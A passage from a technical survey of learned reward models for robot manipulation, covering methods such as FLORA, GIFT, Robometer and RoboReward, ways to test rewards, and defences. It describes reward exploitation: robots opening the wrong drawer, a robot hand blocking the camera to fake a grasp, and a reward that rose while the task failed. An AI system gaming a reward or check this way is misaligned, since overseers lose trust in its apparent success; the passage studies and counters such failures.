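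Images made the problem worse. In another of their tasks, the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. When the colours were swapped, the accuracy of a reward that used images fell from 83% to 17%, while the accuracy of one that used the simulator's exact measurements fell from 98% to 54%. A reward that uses measurements can still favour the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), a simulated arm that should have reached for a target learned to fold up and spin, because its reward favoured distance from the target along one axis.

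Adversarial methods have a further difficulty as the robot improves. Early in training, a discriminator can recognize the robot's attempts by their poor results, but as those results become more like the demonstrator's, it has to rely more on irrelevant differences. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on simulated arms. An arm trained with Ho and Ermon's method could lift a block, but it failed when two extra blocks lay on the table.

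Żołna and colleagues reduced the problem by using the opening frames of the robot's attempts and the person's demonstrations, before either had done anything useful. Any difference between these two sets of frames must be irrelevant to the task, so they penalized the discriminator whenever it told the sets apart better than chance. They also ended the robot's attempts early once it started to succeed. The robot then learned to lift the block even when its gripper was a different colour from the demonstrator's. The method can't stop the discriminator from using differences that appear only later, such as a person's shadow falling across the bin as she drops the cup.

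### FLORA: scoring tracked motion

FLORA, the method that Xu and colleagues used to open a box and insert a peg on a real arm, keeps most visual details out of the reward from the start. It learns from five demonstrations:

1. A person or an object detector marks the gripper, the object and the target in one reference image.
2. An image-matching model finds the same things in the first frame of every other recording. A tracker then follows points on them in three dimensions, and the program expresses their positions relative to the objects.
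3. A language model divides the demonstrations into stages and writes short programs that estimate progress from the tracked points.
4. A numerical search adjusts the constants in each program using three of the demonstrations. A good program identifies the stages correctly and gives a progress estimate that rises over time.
5. The language model sees how well the programs did on all five demonstrations, then revises them.

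The robot doesn't receive the progress estimate, φ, directly. Its reward at each step is

success signal + [γφ(s′) − φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)],

where m is the highest milestone reached so far and Ψ(m) is the total bonus for reaching it. The first bracket is ordinary potential shaping. On its own, it gives almost the same total to a robot that lifts the cup and drops it as to one that never touches it. For example, if φ rises to 0.7 and falls back to 0, the changes cancel. If there are milestones at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each with a bonus of 0.5, the robot keeps 1 point for the two it passed.

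Xu and colleagues proved that neither bracket changes the best policy, because the milestone bonus is also a form of potential shaping once the state includes m. The best policy is therefore still the one that was best for the success signal alone. The five recordings can speed up learning, but if success means only that the cup lands in the bin, they can't teach a fully trained robot to prefer the detour to carrying the cup across the laptop.

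Several other problems fall outside the guarantee:

- If the classifier that detects success is wrong, the robot can still exploit it.
- Shaping is harmless in attempts that end only if the final potential is zero, and here that includes the milestone bonus. A robot that keeps its bonus after dropping the cup has an incentive that the success signal didn't give it.
- The best policy may take a long time to find. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partly out, but doing so lowers φ and is penalized. A robot that could do the stages in a different order from the demonstrator gets similarly bad guidance.
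- The tracker may lose an object when something blocks the camera's view.

To test reuse on a real arm, the team learned a reward for opening a box, changed the scene, and trained a policy for 30 minutes with the old reward. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved 5 cm in each direction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 0 | 19 |
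| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

This is strong evidence for reuse on one task. The new boxes differed in colour, texture and size but had the same kind of hinge, so opening them required the same motion. In simulations of eight tasks, the reward became less accurate after every kind of change. In the original scenes, its ranking of good, partial and random attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the simulator's own ranking. The correlation was 0.57 after a 40-centimetre shift in position, 0.67 after a 30-degree turn of the camera and 0.53 with altered objects.

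The reward also transfers better when the demonstrations are more varied. For a simulated lever, the team compared sets of five demonstrations that covered all, half or an eighth of the range of positions. All three rewards had correlations of about 0.9 in the original setting. In new positions, the correlations were 0.92, 0.71 and 0.17 respectively, so testing only in the original setting would not have revealed the failure.

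Xu and colleagues credit the written program more than the tracking for this robustness, but their evidence is mixed. When they replaced the program with a neural network that used the same tracked points, the correlation fell only from 0.57 to 0.52 in new positions, but from 0.80 to 0.60 in the original scenes. The program seems to help mainly in recognizing failures, which none of the demonstrations contained.

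### GIFT: inferring what the person cares about

FLORA can handle a different box, but it doesn't identify which new objects matter. A person who keeps coffee away from a laptop probably wants to keep juice away from a camera too. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) use almost the same example in *GIFT*. A reward learned from the coffee demonstrations might encode "avoid laptops", when the person intended to keep liquids away from things that water can damage.

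Their method fits an ordinary maximum-entropy reward and then leaves it unchanged. A language model, GPT-4o, does the rest:

1. It compares the person's demonstrations with reference trajectories, such as the shortest path in the same scene. The program supplies both as lists of named measurements, including the distances between objects.
2. It describes the intention that would explain the difference.
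3. In a new scene, it matches each object to a training object that plays the same role, or labels it irrelevant.
4. The program scores the new scene as if it contained the matched training objects.

For the cup job, the juice would count as coffee, the camera as the laptop and a fork as irrelevant. GIFT leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not fix the problem in the 5-metre room. The robot would carry juice over the camera there for the same reason it carries coffee over the laptop. It would also protect an expensive camera and a cheap calculator equally, because GIFT either matches an object or ignores it.

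Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. They measured how often the reward scored the trajectory the person would prefer higher than an alternative. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without first inferring an intention. After a demonstration of packing a paintbrush for an art class, matching by appearance or description tended to rank a broomstick or a toothbrush above modelling clay.

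GIFT also inferred intentions from demonstrations on a real Franka arm. For two tasks, each method scored four possible trajectories that moved different objects, and GIFT favoured the right one. This shows GIFT can choose between a few prepared motions, but the robot didn't learn a new policy from the reward.

Much of the generalization comes from GPT-4o and its prompt rather than from the demonstrations. The prompt tells it to describe categories instead of particular objects. That suits someone who wants to protect electronics in general, but would be wrong for someone who cares only about her own laptop. Demonstrations of packing a paintbrush also fit both "art supplies" and "painting supplies", but only "art supplies" includes modelling clay. GIFT doesn't query the person when it is uncertain. The experiments also supplied the objects' names, which a real robot would have to work out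 from its cameras.

Amin and colleagues derive a limit on how far the matching can move a score from the one the learned reward would have given the new objects directly. This limit offers little reassurance, since they matched objects because those direct scores are unreliable.

### Learning one reward model for many tasks

FLORA and GIFT need demonstrations for each kind of task. An alternative is to train one large model on recordings of many tasks and specify in words which task it should score.

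The usual training label is t/T, where t is the index of the current frame and T is the number of frames in a successful recording. A quarter of the way through the cup recording, the label is 0.25, and at the end it is 1. Nobody has to score the frames, but the labels are accurate only if the person makes steady progress. Progress also never falls in these recordings, so a model could do well just by estimating how much time has passed.

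*Rewinding* gives the model examples of lost progress by playing a successful video forwards and then partly backwards. With ten frames, the program might play frames 1 to 8 and then return to frame 5, so the progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.8 and then fall to 0.5. The result looks like a robot undoing its work, but it doesn't resemble every kind of failure. For example, a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot lowering it carefully, not the cup slipping out of the gripper.

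Real failures would help, but it's hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid this by also training on comparisons. Robometer starts from a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters that can process images and text. It estimates progress and the chance of success at each frame, and when it receives two videos, it predicts which one does the task better. The comparisons come from three sources:

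- **Attempts of different quality.** A successful attempt should beat a failed attempt at the same task.
- **Different tasks.** A video that matches the instruction should beat one that shows something else, and the progress label for the wrong task is zero.
- **Rewound videos.** The forward version should beat the rewound one.

The comparisons improve the progress estimates because the same network produces both. The researchers measured how well the final progress scores ranked attempts by quality in recordings from scenes outside the training data. Kendall's tau was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well.

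The training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 robot embodiments, as well as videos of people. That total counts some recordings more than once, because each camera view or part of a long task can count as a separate trajectory. In one source, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 trajectories. About 140,000 trajectories come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated, so the set contains far fewer real failures than its size suggests.

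Liang and colleagues report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative, but these figures come from different uses of the model:

- **Practice on a real arm.** The robot started with the pretrained policy π₀, which succeeded 20% of the time on each of two tasks. On a one-stage task, practice with Robometer raised success to 85%, compared with 55% for the next best reward model. On a two-stage task, the figures were 70% and 20%. The average of the two ratios is about 2.5.
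- **Learning from fixed recordings.** With a mixture of good and poor demonstrations on another robot, the ratio was 2.4.
- **Choosing recordings to copy.** The ratio of 4.5 comes from using Robometer to select data for fine-tuning a policy by imitation. No robot trained on its reward in this experiment.

Each success rate comes from 20 trials. The results show that one model can serve several purposes without new demonstrations of the task, but they don't show that reinforcement learning with Robometer is 4.5 times as successful.

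### RoboReward and the source of bad examples

The alternative reward model in those experiments was RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). It was trained to score each whole attempt once, at the end, from 1 for no success to 5 for a perfect result. It doesn't estimate progress at every frame, so the robot gets less guidance about which part of an attempt was good.

Most of the training examples of failure or partial success come from successful videos. A program keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and a partial success if it was to put the pepper on a shelf. The program also cuts videos short before the task is finished. Another model checks the results and discards doubtful ones. Together with human-scored attempts by real robots, the training set has 45,072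 examples.

When the team trained a smaller version of the model without the altered examples, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5. The error hardly changed on attempts by the type of robot that had supplied the real failures, so real failures from a single type of robot were enough for that type but not for the others.

RoboReward was also useful for training a real robot. A WidowX arm practised two tasks in scenes that were not in the reward model's training data, and the team compared the results with those from using a person's judgments of success as the reward.

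| Task | Before practice | RoboReward | Person's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% |

The gap between the last two columns is one rough estimate of how much the reward model's mistakes hurt learning, since each result comes from only 20 trials. In the Robometer experiments, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because a high score also ended the attempt, the robot stopped early and learned to repeat the mistake. Robometer's larger gains in these experiments partly reflect better detection of success, which matters most when no person is watching.

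### What these models keep from inverse reinforcement learning

These models still turn demonstrations into a reward and need a contrast set. Wrong instructions, rewound videos and failed attempts provide the contrast, as the direct path and the corner route did for the cup reward. However, a designer assembles most of this set in advance, and, as with the other frozen rewards, the robot's behaviour during practice is never added to it.

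They also drop the assumption that a person chose her trajectory over the available alternatives. Training uses neither a model of the demonstrator nor the dynamics. The models can therefore learn from a million recordings of different robots, but t/T contains almost no information about trade-offs. If one person carries the cup across the laptop and another takes the wide detour, the labels run from near 0 to 1 in both recordings. Training on those labels gives a model no basis for favoring either route when the instruction is "put the cup in the bin".

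A general model therefore doesn't solve the problem of the 5-metre detour, because it doesn't represent the trade-off between path length and distance from the laptop. A more detailed instruction, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop", might help if the training data contained enough similar instructions. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer isn't trained to recognize dangerous states and can't detect a weak grip or excessive force until the result becomes visible.

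### Where a few examples from the new setting help

General models reduce the number of demonstrations a new task needs, but recordings from the setting where the robot will work can still improve them. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues improved Robometer with just five recordings per task, mostly of failures. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, which raised Kendall's tau on that data from 0.44 to 0.80. Fine-tuning the underlying vision-language model in the same way, without Robometer's earlier training, reached only 0.10, so the best result required both the general training and the new recordings.

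New examples help most when they show a choice that the old ones didn't. Suppose the person in the 5-metre room records the cup job once and takes the long way round the laptop. Refitting the maximum-entropy reward to all 11 recordings lowers the predicted chance of crossing the laptop from 99% to 64%. A second recording of the same choice lowers it to 42%, and a robot that maximizes the reward then takes the detour.

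The refit also suggests that the reward has the wrong form. To explain two 5-metre detours, it has to give length much less weight, so it predicts that she would take the wide detour 35% of the time in the original room, where she took it in only one of ten recordings. A designer could try a reward in which each extra metre counts for less than the one before, and check it by asking her to record a few detours of other lengths.

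## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

A person can work out what a robot would do with the cup reward by reading its two weights, but a neural network with billions of parameters is too large to understand this way and has to be tested. The easiest tests need only recordings. Later ones require training a new policy on the reward, and then running trials on the robot in the place where it will work.

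### Scoring held-out attempts

A sensible first test is to plot the reward over time for recordings that were not used to fit it. These should include successes, failures and reversals, in which the robot achieves something and then undoes it. A sound reward rises during successes, stays low when nothing gets done, and drops during reversals, such as when the robot puts a cup in a bin and then takes it out.

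Many papers report a narrower test, the *value-order correlation*, which measures how closely the reward's scores follow the order of the frames in a successful video. A program that ignores the images and outputs t/T, the fraction of the video that has passed, gets a correlation of 1 because its scores rise with every frame. Time and progress increase together in a successful demonstration, so the test can't show which of them the reward measures. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the reward measures progress, though a low one can reveal a fault.

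Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K to separate the two. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, with the failures that arose naturally. Annotators marked when each condition of a task became true and when it stopped being true. Four groups of videos separate success from the signs that usually accompany it:

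- **Motion without effect.** The robot makes a wiping motion with an empty gripper.
- **Broken constraints.** It grasps and places an object properly, but chooses the wrong object or destination.
- **An achievement later lost.** It puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over.
- **The decisive view missing.** The camera doesn't show whether the task is done.

The team tested 27 evaluators, including 19 versions of specialized reward models and seven general-purpose vision-language models. The table shows a selection. The "Final scores" column gives Kendall's tau between each evaluator's last score and how complete the attempt really was. The last two columns cover one-second steps in which the state of the task got worse.

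| Evaluator | Frame-order correlation | Final scores | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | None reported |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

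Final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts. The attempt that the best evaluators scored highest on a task was the most complete at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Among the tenth of attempts that Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked highest, full successes were about twice as common as they were overall.

Moment-to-moment scores were much worse. RoboReward scored 4% partly because its five-point scale is too coarse to register small changes. But models with finer scales also missed most falls or reported many that hadn't happened. About nine in ten steps were improvements, so a program that always answered "rising" beat half of the specialized single-camera evaluators on a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight. When time and the true state of the task diverged, nearly two-thirds of the evaluators usually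 followed time more closely than the task.

The four groups also expose different weaknesses. VLAC-Cut gave at least half of the failures in the first two groups a final score typical of a success, whereas Robometer did so for only a few. Robometer also detected more than half of the lost achievements, but no specialized evaluator detected more than half of the falls that followed a placement in the wrong spot. Unlike a dropped object, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the view was inadequate, and most of those comparing two images at a time still reported progress when the camera showed nothing of the task.

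A held-out set should also include attempts that reach the goal in a way people would reject. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with people's judgments of real robot videos. The models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video from the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three rewards kept rising. In another video, two of the rewards kept rising while nuts spilled outside the plate.

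A reward that does well on recordings may still train a robot poorly. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of simulated robots trained on it, but the rewards they compared ranged from untrained to fully trained. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared rewards of more similar quality on real robots and found a much weaker relationship.

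### Comparing the reward with a known one

In a simulator, or on a benchmark with a trusted reward, we can measure the distance between the learned reward and the reference without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping and changes of scale alter the numbers without altering the best behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

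C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average runs over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently. Any potential added to R cancels out of C. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

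Suppose a cup is either on the desk or in the bin, γ is 0.9, and the true reward is 10 points for each step that ends with the cup in the bin. We compare this reward with two learned rewards, weighting all four transitions equally.

| Transition | True reward | Bonus with refund | Bonus without refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk to desk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desk to bin | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Bin to desk | 0 | −100 | 0 |
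| Bin to bin | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance using the raw numbers | | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| EPIC distance | | 0 | 0.67 |

To standardize the bonus with refund, we need the average reward over transitions from each state, which is 50 for the desk and −50 for the bin. The entry for "desk to bin" becomes 100 + 0.9 × (−50) − 50 − 0 = 5. For the true reward, both averages are 5, and the same entry is 10 + 4.5 − 5 − 4.5 = 5. The other three entries also match, so the distance is zero. The two rewards are equivalent because 10 points per step forever have a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, the same as a single bonus that the robot loses if it takes the cup out again.

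Without the refund, the robot can earn 100 points every time it takes the cup out and drops it back in. The two learned rewards look about equally good in the raw numbers, but EPIC clearly distinguishes them.

EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that don't show in a trained policy's behavior. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. They lead to the same route if the robot never slips, but to different routes if it sometimes does. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, even though they would look equivalent to someone watching a robot that never slips.

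A small distance limits how much return the robot can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, even under new dynamics, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the resulting policies make. To show what happens when it doesn't, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except for a larger prize at a remote spot in a maze. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's movements, but 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random movements, which sometimes reached the spot. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

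EPIC's broad coverage includes impossible transitions, such as a cup jumping across the room, because it draws states independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards are inaccurate on such transitions, and proposes a distance, DARD, that uses the dynamics to choose transitions. Computing EPIC exactly also requires every transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes is feasible only in small environments.

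In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) defined a family of distances that also ignore reward differences with no effect under the given dynamics. They proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a fraction of the range of possible returns. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both DARD and EPIC. A STARC distance applies to only one set of dynamics, so a user who expects a heavier gripper has to compute it again.

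Estimates from samples can also be noisy. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, when the true value was 0, although their estimates for rewards that were not equivalent were larger. Most robot projects have no reference reward, so they can't use this test, but comparing several learned rewards can still show where they disagree.

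### Training a new policy from scratch

A reward that trained one policy successfully may fail to train another. The first policy learned while the reward was changing, and the final reward may not contain all the guidance that earlier versions provided. The drop from 84.7% to 34% in the almond-pouring experiment was an early example. The test is to freeze the reward, use it to train a new policy from random weights, and measure that policy's performance by something other than the learned reward.

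Gleave and colleagues ran this test on AIRL in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used. Higher scores are better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.1 | −30.7 |
| True reward | | −5.2 |

Both original policies performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, but both learned rewards failed when used to train new policies. Fu and colleagues had reported much better results for a new policy trained on the state-only reward, so a method's success in one implementation is not enough to trust it in another.

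In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied why a learned reward that trains one policy well can fail to train later ones, using rewards fitted to comparisons instead of demonstrations. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, they trained the original policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the reward was being learned. More training improved the original policy but worsened the policies later trained on the same reward. With 8 million steps, most of the comparisons showed good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that this left the reward with too little information about an untrained policy's clumsy movements. The effect didn't appear clearly in their small grid environments.

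A new policy also needs to train long enough to expose the reward's faults, because a reward that works for 100,000 steps may fail after a million. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), rewards corrected with human feedback mostly still worked when used to train new policies. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the original had.

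If a policy fails this test, either the learned reward or the optimizer could be at fault. Training another policy on a success signal, with the same optimizer and budget, helps to tell which. If that policy also fails, the first failure doesn't count against the learned reward. On a tabletop task like those in the MPAIL2 study, each extra run would take about an hour, plus time for the trials.

### Measuring success independently

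The last test is whether the robot completes the task. The learned reward can't be used to check this, because the policy was trained to score well on it. A person who sees only the reward's inputs can also be fooled. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people watched a robot hand from one camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle. A second camera angle or a weight sensor under the object would have shown that the robot wasn't holding it.

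The trials should use the objects, lighting, clutter and starting positions that the robot will meet in deployment. Testers should also count harmful outcomes separately from failures, because a robot that gets the cup into the bin may still have spilled coffee on the way. Detecting rare harms takes many trials. If the robot spills nothing in 20 attempts, its true spill rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts without a spill.

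### Why optimization finds the errors

*Reward exploitation* is when a policy raises its learned reward without doing the task better. It can happen whenever the reward has some errors and the search favours high scores, even if the reward isn't badly wrong. Suppose a robot considers many equally good plans, and the reward's error for each is random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 plans will look 0.25 better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 will look 0.39 better, so searching more plans finds larger errors even though the reward hasn't changed.

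Neural networks can make far larger errors where they have no data. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grids, the original policies mostly stayed in one room, so the learned reward for the other room was largely a guess. Some new policies went there because the learned reward was wrongly high.

In the extreme case, a robot trained on a faulty reward learns nothing useful. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that practised a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The model often signalled success too early. The reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

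### What CriticHack found

Exploitation is harder to notice when the robot is also improving. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the drawer above stood partly open. The researchers trained it on frozen scores from Robometer and, for comparison, on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then counted how often it opened the wrong drawer.

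| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward (8B) | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Judged by success rate alone, all three looked good. Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when it was tested against only wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this problem because most other failures achieved very little and were easy to recognize.

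A formula explains the result. If training maximizes reward with a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting policy, the ideal outcome multiplies the starting probability of each kind of attempt by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The table applies this formula to the average scores, with β = 0.5 chosen to give about the right amount of change.

| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Predicted share | Share after training |
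|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Opening the wrong drawer became more common even though it scored slightly less than success, because it scored far more than the failures it replaced. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of the alternatives. Under stronger optimization, the highest scores matter most. In two runs of a more restricted version of the experiment, wrong-drawer attempts became dominant and the success rate fell.

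Before training, a user can test a learned reward by recording the starting policy's attempts, labeling each type of failure, scoring the recordings with the reward, and checking whether any harmful type scores higher than the behaviors it competes with. This check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. The prediction was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In one cube-stacking arrangement, the check predicted trouble, and the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69% of attempts after training, up from 20%. The check predicted no trouble in two other arrangements, and the error disappeared in both.

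The check covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes. Training can also create new behaviour, which the formula doesn't predict.

The team then ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 10% after training on the simulator's record, so the problem carried over to hardware. Success rates were similar, at 18% and 20%, and comparing them alone would again have missed the problem.

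### Defences and their costs

The same study offers the most specific repair. After each simulated attempt, the program moves every object that the instruction doesn't mention back to where it started, renders the images again, and scores the new images with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. The method needs a simulator, and it would hide side effects that matter. If the robot knocked over a laptop while following an instruction to put the cup in the bin, the laptop would be upright again before scoring. Removing all reward when another object moves doesn't solve this, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

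*Confidence gating* withholds reward when the model is unsure. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each short clip of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. The robot gets a point only if the match is strong and further along in the demonstration than any earlier match. In a pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. It earned 88% as much with Robometer's progress estimates, and 1.9 times as much with RARM without the gate. After 30 practice attempts, a real two-armed robot trained with the gated reward passed an object between its hands in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 when trained with a success signal alone.

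A gate that is too strict may also give no reward to a robot that finds a good method unlike the demonstration. Because the progress estimate never falls, the gated reward doesn't penalize the robot for undoing its work.

Other defences are more general:

- **Averaging several rewards.** McKinney and colleagues trained five networks on different samples of the data. Errors in places without data partly cancelled, and every new policy in their grid did at least as well as the original. Fitting and running the reward takes about five times as much computing, and averaging can't remove an error that all five share.
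- **Adding real failures.** Tian and colleagues showed a vision-language model examples of failed attempts before asking it to score new ones. Written descriptions hardly helped, but videos improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Harder tasks needed examples with a score for every moment, which gave about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.
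- **Using more cameras.** In RRM-Bench-1K, five evaluators with separate inputs for each camera did better with one poor view and two others than with one good view. The extra cameras need mounting and synchronizing, and the results still depended on which camera came first.
- **Optimizing less.** Stopping early or limiting changes to the policy reduces exploitation, but it also reduces learning. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training only delayed them.

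### Matching the tests to the use

Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that the more strongly a reward is optimized, the more accurate it needs to be. Filtering applies a reward once to existing recordings, whereas a policy in training produces new attempts in response to the reward thousands of times.

| Use | What the reward must get right | Tests it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Final scores that separate good recordings from bad ones | Held-out successes and failures of the same tasks, including wrong objects and motion without effect; a person's check of some accepted recordings |
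| Ranking attempts | The order of attempts at the same task, especially near the top | The tests for filtering; agreement with people's rankings, including careless and unsafe successes; a separate check of the top choices |
| Training a policy | Scores throughout an attempt, including states that no recording contains | All of the above; reversals and missing views; scores for the starting policy's own failures; reward distance where a reference exists; retraining from scratch; independent counts of success and harm in the conditions of use |
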